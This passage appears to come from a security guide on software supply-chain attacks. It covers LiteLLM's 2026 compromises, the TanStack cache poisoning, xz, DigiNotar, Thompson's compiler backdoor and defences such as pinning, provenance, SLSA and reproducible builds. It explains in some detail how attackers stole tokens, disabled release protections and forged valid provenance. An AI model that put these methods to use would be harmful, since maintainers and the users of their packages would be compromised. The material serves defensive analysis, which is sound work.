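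On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they apparently uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's pipeline. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. The next day, Jan Schaumann warned a public security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) and also attributed the compromise to Trivy.

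The releases may have done a great deal of damage in only 40 minutes. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that they may have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives a basis for the number of organisations, reporting that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A domain's presence in such an archive shows that some data connected with the company leaked, but doesn't show that anyone broke into the company.

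The malicious packages did not reach LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle containing the program and everything it needs to run. This was because LiteLLM built the image from a file that listed an exact version of each dependency, and the build didn't take LiteLLM itself from PyPI. People who installed LiteLLM from PyPI were safe if they had fixed the version at 1.82.6 or earlier. Some of those affected had never chosen to install LiteLLM, but another package they used had installed the newest version as a dependency.

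### Pinning

Pinning a dependency means specifying exactly which version to use, so that the build doesn't pick up a new one automatically. This makes a build less likely to install a malicious version. Suppose a pipeline runs every 144 minutes, or ten times a day, and installs the newest version of a package each time. If a malicious version is available for 40 minutes, the chance that a build installs it is 40/144, or 28 per cent. For a team that pins the package and upgrades once a month, at a random moment, the chance is 40 in 43,200 (the number of minutes in a 30-day month), or about 0.09 per cent.

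How much a pin protects depends on what it refers to. A project that pins a version number trusts the registry to keep serving the same files under that number, while one that pins a GitHub tag trusts everyone who can move the tag. In Trivy's case, attackers moved the tags. The safest pin is a hash, which, like a checksum, is computed from the content. A commit's hash covers its files, author, date and description, and the commit before it. The attackers could copy the descriptions of Trivy's old commits, but their commits had different hashes, so a project that had pinned trivy-action by hash would have kept running the old code.

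Aqua recommends hashes and warns against relying on GitHub's "immutable" release badge instead. GitHub showed that badge beside the redirected tags, perhaps because the attackers had locked their own malicious versions in place. In different places, Aqua gives two explanations for why one tag was not redirected. One is that GitHub's immutability feature protected it, and the other is that it already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their changes. If the second is right, the unchanged tag is not evidence that the feature works.

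Pinning a component doesn't pin the other software it downloads. A project could pin trivy-action by hash and still let it download the newest version of the scanner, which was malicious for over three hours on 19 March. A team that pins its direct dependencies but not the packages they bring in has likewise pinned only a small part of what it installs. Package managers can write a lock file that records the exact version and hash of every direct and indirect dependency.

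Pinning is easy to set up, but someone then has to do the upgrades, because a pin blocks security fixes as well as malware. In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a verified release. It had verified that 1.82.6 was free of the attackers' code, but a later advisory from LiteLLM (2026) disclosed a serious flaw in how its server checked users' keys, present in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Users who pinned 1.82.6 in March and then forgot about the pin avoided the malicious packages but were exposed to this flaw.

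### Isolated jobs and short-lived credentials

Pinning would probably have kept the malicious scanner out of LiteLLM's pipeline. Isolation would have made it far less useful to the attackers once it was in, because a scanner can read the code without having access to the publishing password. After the attack, the company began to split its pipeline into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing.

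The credentials have to be kept out of the scanner's job entirely, because a secret that any step of a job can use is best regarded as available to every step. Aqua found that on machines provided by GitHub, the Trivy malware extracted secrets from the memory of the process that ran the job. On other machines, it searched more than 50 places where developers usually keep keys.

Isolation makes builds slower and requires separate setup for each job. The jobs also have to pass files to each other, and an attack can spread through those files. If an attacker compromises the build job and uses it to pass on a malicious package, the publishing job will publish it, however well isolated that job is. A compromised scanner can also still report that a dangerous package is safe. For the support assistant, the company should run its scanner in a job with no credentials, and then check separately who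 can change what reaches the publishing job.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Before March, LiteLLM kept a permanent PyPI credential in its pipeline. It has since moved to PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which doesn't need one. When a publishing job starts, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the job's repository and workflow (a file of instructions for an automated job). If these match the ones the package's owner has registered with PyPI, PyPI issues a credential that expires within minutes. If attackers stole LiteLLM's credentials on 19 or 22 March, a credential of this kind would have expired by the 24th.

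This creates a new reliance, because PyPI now issues a credential to whoever can run the right workflow, so control of the GitHub account amounts to control of the package. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) describes two malicious versions of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents, published on 17 November. The second added code to request the identity statements that GitHub issues to running jobs. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one is useful, but they do little against an attacker who still has access when the next one is issued.

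### Revoking every credential at once

Replacing stolen credentials is standard advice, but organisations often do it incompletely. When Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, some old ones remained valid, which made the attack of 19 March possible. Aqua contained that attack within about three hours, but on 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal code public. PyPI quarantined the first malicious version of Microsoft's toolkit after 31 minutes, and the attackers uploaded the second two minutes later.

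Replacing stolen credentials one at a time fails when one of them lets the attacker read the replacements. Suppose an attacker holds a publishing password and a token that can read the pipeline's secrets. If the company changes the password on Monday but doesn't cancel the token until Tuesday, the attacker can read the new password on Monday evening. The company has to cancel both before it issues new ones. To do that, it needs a list of every credential the compromised system could reach, and every credential those credentials could reach. A trust map that records which accounts each program holds provides most of that list.

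Stolen credentials also have to be cancelled quickly. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), citing the news site The Record, reports that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the October attack on LiteLLM. There was more time in March, when Aqua published guidance for Trivy's users four days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. If the attackers already had LiteLLM's publishing credentials when the guidance came out on 20 March, the company behind LiteLLM could still have prevented the attack by cancelling them.

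Revoking every credential interrupts a project's work. LiteLLM paused its releases in March and published no new version until the 30th. In October it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except for one account that it was sure the attacker had not touched. Revoking a token can also trigger further damage. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reports that the Tensorlake malware monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, under certain conditions, could wipe the victim's home directory if someone revoked one. A company that suspects this kind of malware should first take the infected machine out of use and then revoke its tokens as soon as possible. The tokens should be revoked despite the risk, because a wiped laptop is usually a smaller loss than a hijacked package.

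### Waiting before an upgrade

Dholakia and Jaff also planned for LiteLLM to wait until a new version of a dependency had been public for some time before adopting it, so that somebody else would discover any problem first. In the cases described here, people found the problem quickly.

| Malicious release (2026) | Time from publication to removal or detection |
|---|---|
| Trivy program 0.69.4, 19 March | 3 hours 20 minutes |
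| Redirected trivy-action tags, 19 March | about 12 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, 24 March | about 40 minutes |
| Tensorlake's npm package, 8 October | about 11 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI, 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Microsoft's agent toolkit 1.26.1, 17 November | 31 minutes |

A one-day wait would have outlasted every attack in the table, but the table contains only attacks that were detected, and mostly ones that were easy to detect. The LiteLLM malware in March was discovered because of a programming error. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware ran whenever Python started and also started Python itself, so it kept launching copies until a user's machine ran out of memory. The user investigated and published his findings. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and malware designed to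 do nothing for a month would pass any shorter waiting period.

Waiting also raises a free-rider problem. If every user waited a week, no user would be harmed in the first week, so none would notice an attack. Security firms reduce this problem because they examine new packages without depending on them. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that in October a researcher at the firm Upwind raised the alarm 27 minutes after the malicious version appeared. But an ordinary user who had just installed the package made the March discovery, and nobody would find an attack that way if everyone waited.

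A waiting period also doesn't help when an attacker replaces an old version. The redirected Trivy tags had version numbers from years earlier, and the commits they pointed to had forged dates to match. A tool that judged age by version number or commit date would have accepted them immediately. A waiting period therefore has to be combined with pinning by hash.

The main drawback of waiting to upgrade is that security fixes arrive late. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that users were advised on 15 October 2026 to install a LiteLLM patch immediately. Six days later, an attacker published the malicious version. A team that always upgraded at once was protected against the flaws but then exposed to the malware, while one that always waited two weeks avoided the malware but left its server open to anyone who knew about the flaws.

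Publishing a fix makes that second risk worse, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents have made this so fast that a published fix immediately shows attackers how to exploit the flaw. For the most severe flaws, LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes privately first and publish them later. This helps organisations with access to the private registry but leaves everyone else unknowingly vulnerable for longer, although attackers won't know about the flaw either unless they find it themselves.

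A sensible rule is to delay routine upgrades but not fixes for known, serious flaws that affect how the team uses the package. Someone needs to check that such a fix is real, ideally against an advisory from a source other than the package itself. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the delay by labelling a malicious release "urgent security fix". Aqua followed a version of this rule for its own commercial product, which takes in new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. The company reports that the malicious scanner never entered that product. It had an interest in reporting this, but the delay makes the claim plausible.

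### How the hardened pipeline failed in October

By October, LiteLLM had made many of these improvements. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German news report, lists releases from a private repository, Trusted Publishing, signed images, and a publishing account usable only from one office laptop. The release pipeline still built, signed and published malware as LiteLLM 1.107.0 on 21 October.

The company has acknowledged that its first explanations were partly wrong. Early news reports, including those by Help Net Security and IT-Administrator, repeat its initial belief that the attacker found GitHub tokens in log files. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) replaced that account on 23 October, after the company had finished its investigation.

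According to them, the attack began with an experimental tool, LiteLLM's Agent Platform, which let coding agents propose changes to the company's code on GitHub. On 27 May somebody published a configuration file that contained the platform's master key. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked on 10 October, when the attacker used it to get into the platform.

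The platform held a GitHub token so that it could submit its agents' proposals. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's authority, although a special account with permission only to submit proposals could have been used. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it didn't ask for a second factor before sensitive changes. With the token, the attacker now controlled every repository the company kept on GitHub.

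Next the attacker added temporary branches (parallel copies of the code) to internal repositories and ran jobs in them that collected the secrets available to the pipeline. This step took about a minute, according to The Hacker News' timeline, and yielded two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had deleted roughly 6,000 old branches after the March attack to prevent this kind of abuse, but that doesn't stop someone with permission to create new ones.

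The remaining barriers were the rules about who could change and approve a release. The attacker first tried to change the release process through the normal procedure but couldn't get approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restriction and pushed the change through. The change made the company's pipeline fetch LiteLLM's source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a stranger's repository with an extra hyphen in its name, instead of "BerriAI/litellm".

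A release normally also needed approval from the account tied to the office laptop. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway. They believe the attacker used separate tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the logs. If so, the stricter rule might not have prevented the attack, but it would have made it more conspicuous in the logs.

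PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23 UTC. It was early morning in California, and removing the Docker images took another hour because the company had to wake the people who had access. Meanwhile, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious image. The official image had been the safe choice in March, but it was unsafe in October because the attacker controlled the pipeline that built it. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe both times.

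Download figures suggest that pinning protected a large share of LiteLLM's users. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM has about 23 million downloads a week, which comes to some 237,000 in an average period of 1 hour 44 minutes. On those figures, only about one download in five was of the newest version. The rest were presumably of older versions, many of them pinned. The estimate is crude, since downloads vary by the hour and one busy pipeline can account for thousands.

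In a later post, LiteLLM (2026) discusses why the hardening after March did not prevent the October attack, though the root-cause analysis already explains much of the reason. The March controls guarded against a malicious tool stealing a publishing credential from inside the pipeline. In October, the attacker acted as an owner who could rewrite the pipeline's rules. Trusted Publishing then issued a valid credential, and the signing step signed what the pipeline had built. By the Orange Book's standard, the pipeline was not secure, because an outsider could rewrite its protections.

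Two omissions, neither in the release process itself, gave the attacker that power. If somebody had revoked the master key in May, it would have been useless in October. If the platform had used an account that could only propose changes, the attacker would have had to get a malicious proposal past the reviewers, who did refuse one. Revoking a key takes minutes, and setting up a limited account takes perhaps an afternoon, plus some extra work whenever the tool needs another permission.

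An analyst mapping LiteLLM's releases would probably have listed the publishing account and, especially after March, the scanner. She could easily have left out an experimental tool that was not used to build or publish anything. She would have found it by asking who can switch off each rule that protects a release, and then where those people's credentials are stored.

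## Checking what signatures and provenance records prove

The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a valid signature because the company's own pipeline signed it. A signature is only as trustworthy as the process that produces it, so an analyst has to work out exactly what it establishes before relying on it. The same caution applies to source code, which reviewers read to find out what a program does.

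### A back door that the source doesn't show

A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run but few people can read at any length. Anyone who reviews the source of a login program therefore relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how an attacker could exploit that reliance, building up the attack in three stages.

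The first stage is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. It can also carry any amount of extra text, which it copies along with the rest.

In the second stage, a compiler keeps information that has been removed from its source. The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the source of the next. Thompson's example is the code "\v", which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. A programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary can translate "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number is no longer in the source, but each later compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it.

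The third stage turns this into an attack.

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognises the login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows.
2. He adds another rule, which copies itself like the program in the first stage. When the compiler recognises its own source, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. He compiles this source once and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
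4. He deletes both rules from the source.

Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the official compiler gets another compiler with both rules in it. A reviewer can read every line of the login program and of the compiler and find nothing wrong. According to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on an experimental victim, who never noticed. The victim even examined the binaries with a disassembler, which displays machine instructions in readable form, but the compiler had tampered with the disassembler too.

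Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the idea ten years earlier, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out using computers, since he added that an attacker could hide the same trick in a processor's built-in instructions. The attack is also harder to sustain than his lecture implies, because the rules must still match the compiler's source after other programmers have rewritten parts of it.

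### Diverse double-compiling

Two decades later, Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a practical test for such a back door that uses a second compiler to check the first. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary and s its published source, and suppose A's developers built it with an earlier copy of itself. Let T be a compiler from somewhere else. The tester does the following.

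1. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler, B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, which gives a compiler C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will normally look quite different from A, because T generates different machine instructions. But if A is clean, A and B are two translations of the same source and should behave identically. A clean A produces a copy of itself from s, so C, which B produces from s, should equal A. If A contains Thompson's rules and T does not, B and C are both clean, and C differs from A.

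*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* lists the test's requirements. The compiler must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. If it writes the current time into each binary, for example, the tester has to allow for that. T must be able to compile s and must not contain a back door that affects this test. T may be slow, or even malicious in some unrelated way. If a different compiler built A, the tester uses that compiler's source in the first step.

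The assumption about T is easier to defend than it looks, because the tester can choose T after the attacker has acted, or write a new one. If each compiler had a 1 per cent chance of containing the right back door, the chance that three independent choices of T all contained it would be one in a million. As with packages, the 1 per cent figure is invented, and independence is doubtful because some compilers share code or developers.

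Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one deliberately given a back door. He also formally proved that the method works if its assumptions hold. A match means that reviewers can read source code instead of binaries, but they still have to read it. Wheeler notes that in 2016 people discovered a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. The test would not usually catch that, because a compiler passes if such a feature is in its source. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since the tester may have the wrong version of the source.

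### What a signature proves

To sign a file, software computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that somebody who could use the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show who that was, whether they had read the file, or whether the file came from the project's published source code.

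The attack on xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use, exploited that last gap. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why remote logins on a test machine had slowed by about half a second and found a back door in xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the right to publish releases. Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in the public repository as compressed test files. The script that unpacked it during a build was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download.

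Tan's signature on that archive was valid because he was entitled to sign it. Someone who compared the archive with the repository would have found the extra script. But such archives often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference might not have looked suspicious.

Checking a signature also requires knowing whose public key it is. On the web, a company called a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a certain site. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose certificates they accept. In 2011 any authority on the list could sign a certificate for any site, so the security of Google's site depended on companies that Google had never dealt with.

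### DigiNotar and certificate transparency

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority on that list. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its network and issued himself at least 531 certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody then used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran and read their traffic, without having to break Gmail or its encryption. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false certificate, nearly all of them in Iran.

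DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. The fraud became public in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome had detected the false certificate because it had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's own sites, a protection few other sites had. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities, which also cut off Dutch government sites that used its certificates, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

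Engineers at Google responded with certificate transparency, which they published in 2013. Certificate authorities submit each certificate to public, append-only logs. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates unless they come with signed promises from log operators to include them. An attacker who takes over an authority therefore has to log his false certificate or Chrome will reject it, and a company that watches the logs can spot a certificate it never requested. This could have cut the time it took to detect the false Google certificate from about seven weeks to about a day.

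The logs use a structure called a Merkle tree, so checking them takes little data. The log computes a hash of each certificate, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash remains at the top. Changing any certificate changes the top hash. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator only has to supply the neighbouring hash at each level. In a log of about a billion certificates (2³⁰), that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes.

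Certificate transparency does not stop an authority from issuing false certificates, and it detects them only if somebody monitors the logs. A dishonest log operator could show one version of the log to the victim and another to everybody else. Observers can catch this if they compare the top hashes they have received.

### What a provenance record adds

A provenance record links a package to how it was made. The build platform signs the record, which typically contains the package's hash and identifies the source repository, the job that ran, and the platform itself. A provenance record is more useful than a plain signature when an attacker has stolen a publishing password. If users require a record from the project's own pipeline, their software will refuse a package that the attacker uploads directly, as happened with LiteLLM in March.

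The provenance record covers only what the platform could observe. It doesn't show whether the source code is free of malicious code or whether its dependencies are safe. If malicious code runs inside the expected job, the platform will still record that job accurately.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages to npm in about six minutes, all with valid provenance records. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains how the attacker combined three known weaknesses. Tanner Linsley of TanStack gives a detailed timeline in traeai's *Postmortem*.

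The attacker started by exploiting how TanStack handled contributions from strangers. On GitHub, anyone can make their own copy of a project, called a fork, change it, and send the changes back as a pull request for the maintainers to review. TanStack's ordinary tests did not run on the attacker's pull request because no maintainer had approved them. But GitHub's "pull_request_target" trigger starts a job automatically and in the project's own context. This is safe for chores such as labelling pull requests, but TanStack also used it to measure how each one would change the size of its packages. That job had to build the stranger's code, which meant running it.

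The attacker made his fork on 10 May and renamed it to make it harder to find. He opened a pull request the next morning. At 11:11 UTC he added a malicious script of about 30,000 lines, and the size-measuring job ran it.

The script targeted the cache where TanStack's jobs kept downloaded packages, under a label computed from the project's lock file. It altered the stored packages so that GitHub would save them under the label the release job would look for. GitHub saved this poisoned cache at 11:29. Two minutes later, the attacker reverted his pull request so that it showed no differences, closed it and deleted the branch.

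TanStack had anticipated some of this danger and given the size-measuring job read-only permissions. But GitHub saves caches with a separate internal token, which those permissions don't restrict. GitHub also shared one cache between that job and jobs on the main branch, so the cache crossed the trust boundary that TanStack had rightly drawn between them.

Nothing visible happened for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the poisoned cache and ran the malware from it. TanStack used trusted publishing, so the job could request an identity token from GitHub. The malware read the token from the memory of the process running the job and used it to publish directly to npm. The job's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. Another accepted fix started a second release job, and at 19:26 the malware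 published a second malicious version of each package.

The same token let the attacker obtain signed provenance records through Sigstore, a service that signs open-source software. According to SLSA, a project that publishes a standard for build security, the records correctly named GitHub's build service, TanStack's repository and its release job on the main branch. Nobody could have distinguished them from the records of legitimate releases.

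Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, gave The Hacker News a different explanation. Kennedy said a commit from the attacker's fork started a job that could request a publishing token because TanStack had trusted the whole repository. The records seem to be evidence against this, since they list the release job on the main branch.

Each malicious package listed an optional dependency at an address inside TanStack's own GitHub repository. The code was in the attacker's fork, but GitHub serves commits from a project's forks under the original project's address. The code was written to make the optional installation fail after it had run, so npm discarded it and left no trace in the usual folder.

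An outside researcher published an analysis at about 19:50. TanStack could not withdraw most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't allow that when other packages depend on them. People could still install them until npm's staff intervened. Linsley thinks the project was lucky that the malware broke its tests, because an attacker who left them working might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

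### How the attack spread

Like the Shai-Hulud program of 2025, the malware used stolen credentials to infect its victims' other packages. The Hacker News reports that OX Security counted more than 170 affected packages on npm and PyPI, including some from Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath.

At 19:21, about a minute after the first packages appeared, the malicious code ran at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company replaced the credentials it believed the attackers had taken but missed one. An attacker used that credential to copy all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found no unauthorised access to its customers' production systems.

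The attack also affected two OpenAI employees' devices. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, OpenAI states that the malware reached some internal code repositories and took a limited amount of credential material. The company found no evidence of access to user data or of changes to its software. The repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so it replaced the certificates as a precaution and asked Mac users to update by 12 June.

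A thief with OpenAI's signing certificate could give a fake ChatGPT app a valid signature. OpenAI did not revoke the old certificate immediately, because macOS might then have blocked new installations of its real apps. In the meantime, it relied on notarization, a separate approval that macOS also checks for by default. OpenAI stopped new notarizations under the old certificate and expected macOS to block any fake app unless the user overrode the warning. This is a good reason to require two kinds of evidence from different parties.

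OpenAI had already begun installing software to check the provenance of new packages, along with a setting that refuses very recent ones, but neither had reached the two devices. OpenAI believes the updated settings would have prevented the download. The age limit would probably have blocked it, since the package's provenance records were valid.

### Which level did the builder meet?

The Hacker News quoted Ashish Kurmi, a researcher at StepSecurity, describing the records as "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* repeated the claim. If the claim is correct, the attacker defeated the highest level in the standard's build track. The SLSA project replies that the builder met only Level 2.

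SLSA's *Build* defines the levels as follows.

| Level | What the build must provide | Tampering it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A provenance record, possibly unsigned | None, though it helps to catch mistakes |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build platform generates and signs | Changes after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform, where jobs can't influence each other or reach the key that signs the records | Changes during the build |

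At SLSA Level 2, an outsider can't pass off a package built elsewhere as TanStack's, which protects against dependency confusion. But the build platform doesn't have to isolate its jobs. At Level 3, it must prevent one job from planting entries in another's cache and keep the signing secrets away from the steps that developers write. In the TanStack attack, one job poisoned another's cache, and the malware then took the signing identity from memory. The SLSA project therefore argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route.

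SLSA is right about the definitions. Calling a valid record from a Level 2 platform a Level 3 record does not make it one. But SLSA's claim about prevention is weaker than it sounds, because it is partly true by definition. If one job can poison another's cache, the platform doesn't meet Level 3, whatever its operator believes. Users need to know whether a platform that claims Level 3 isolates its jobs, and they can't learn that from a valid signature.

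Level 3 would not stop every attack of this kind either. If the malicious code had arrived in a dependency that the release job was supposed to install, perfect isolation between jobs would not have helped. SLSA acknowledges that once an attacker's code runs inside the right job, no rule applied to the resulting record can undo the damage. It also suggests a simple check, an alert for packages published by failed jobs. Both jobs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so this alert would have exposed the attack within minutes.

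To reach SLSA Level 3, a GitHub project's developers have to use a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, so they rely on whoever controls that procedure. In SLSA's words, "the trust root moves rather than disappears". SLSA is also working on a build environment track, which would let users verify the components of the build platform itself, but somebody will still have to vouch for the tools that do the checking.

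Even the name in a record can be weak evidence, because a name can pass to a new owner. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the firm Bloom Security found npm's trusted publishing identified repositories by name rather than by permanent ID, so the wrong person might have been able to publish. GitHub fixed this on 2 October 2026, nearly four months after Bloom reported it. Bloom sells security products, but the flaw existed whether or not its download figures are accurate.

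### Rebuilding the software independently

Somebody else can check a package without relying on the original builder's account by building the same source and comparing the results. According to SLSA, independent rebuilders would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache. A clean rebuild would have revealed the tampering by producing a different package. It would probably have revealed the October LiteLLM release too, if the rebuilder had used LiteLLM's real repository.

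The comparison works only if the build is reproducible. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the Reproducible Builds project's definition, which is that anyone can make a bit-by-bit identical copy from the same source, build environment and instructions. Builds often fail this test for innocent reasons. Most commonly, the build writes the current time into the file. It may also include the name of the folder where it ran.

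Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, runs two services that look similar but test different things, a distinction that Debian (2026) stresses in a mailing-list post. The older one varies the build conditions to find out what can change the result. The newer one, started in 2024, recreates the conditions of the official build as closely as it can and compares its result with the file that Debian distributes. Only the newer one provides direct evidence about the file on a user's machine. The figures below come from it, except the last, which Reproducible Builds (2026) gives for an independent collection of Android apps.

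| Software | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary 64-bit PCs | 97.2% |
| Debian's next release, for RISC-V processors | 91.6% |
| Debian's current release, for ordinary 64-bit PCs | 95.6% |
| Security updates to the current release, same PCs | 82.7% |
| Apps in the IzzyOnDroid collection | 66.7% |

The Debian figures are from 9 May 2026 and the Android figure is from about a month later. Among the Debian figures, the lowest share is for security updates, which users are advised to install fastest. But only 15 source packages account for the failures, so that share could change quickly.

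These shares also understate the remaining gap. Levsen reports that 60 of the 2,268 packages on one system were not reproducible. That is 97.35 per cent coverage, but an attacker who can choose his target needs only one of the 60. Debian's release team has started to close the gap. Since May it has blocked new packages that nobody can reproduce from entering the next release, along with existing packages that are no longer reproducible, though it allows exceptions. The rule for existing packages is useful for security because a package that suddenly stops matching its source deserves a closer look.

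A rebuild adds little assurance if the same people control both builds, or if the same stolen credentials give access to both. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and asked his audience to set up more, because he didn't want everyone to rely on his. With several services, an attacker has to compromise the original builder and every rebuilding service that a user consults.

Rebuilding would not have caught the xz back door, because anyone who built the released archive would have gotten the same malicious library. Reproducible Builds describes a newer Debian service, debaudit, that covers the step before the build by checking whether the source package matches its stated contents. Thompson's back door could also survive rebuilding, because a rebuilder that recreates the official conditions installs the same compiler and reproduces whatever that compiler inserts. Detecting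 it still requires diverse double-compiling.

Debian's coverage doesn't indicate how well npm or PyPI, where the support assistant's packages come from, are covered. A rebuild can also come too late. Grafana Labs ran the TanStack malware within about a minute, so a rebuild would have helped only if the company's software had refused to install a package until a rebuilder had confirmed it.

### Questions to ask of a signed artefact

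For any signed file, such as a package or program, a checker should ask the following questions and add the people or systems named in the answers to the trust map.

1. Who could use the signing key? The list should include every job and program that could read the key or request a signature, and anyone who can change those jobs.
2. How do I know whose key it is? If the answer is a certificate, the checker relies on the authority that issued it and should find out whether a public log would expose a false one.
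3. Does the signature cover everything that will run? An installer may download more code, which needs its own check.
4. Does the provenance record match expectations written down beforehand? The checker needs the right repository, branch, job and builder, preferably with permanent IDs. A valid record for some other repository is worth nothing.
5. Could anyone else have influenced the build? Shared caches and jobs that run strangers' code are the places to look first. The builder's claimed SLSA level is a starting point, but the checker should find out who has verified it.
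6. Did the build finish normally? A package published by a failed job should be treated as malicious until someone explains it.
7. Has somebody independent rebuilt it? If so, the checker should ask which source and which compiler they used.
8. Is the released source the same as the source that people reviewed?
9. How would I find out if the key were stolen tomorrow? Software that never checks for revoked keys will keep accepting the thief's files.

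Few companies can answer all nine questions for hundreds of packages. The company with the support assistant could start with its scanner, since it both runs the scanner's code and relies on its results as evidence, and with the few packages that run where they could access the assistant's publishing credentials. If it can't answer a question about a package, it should write "unknown" on the map and limit what that package is allowed to do.

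## Finding inputs that can redirect a component's authority

A program whose source code and build haven't been tampered with can still do harm if an attacker can influence how it uses its permissions. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Signatures and provenance records don't help, since nobody has changed the program.

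### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote to a file there called STAT to record which language features people used. To allow this, the company gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. The same directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

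1. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler's licence covered the file and allowed the request.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

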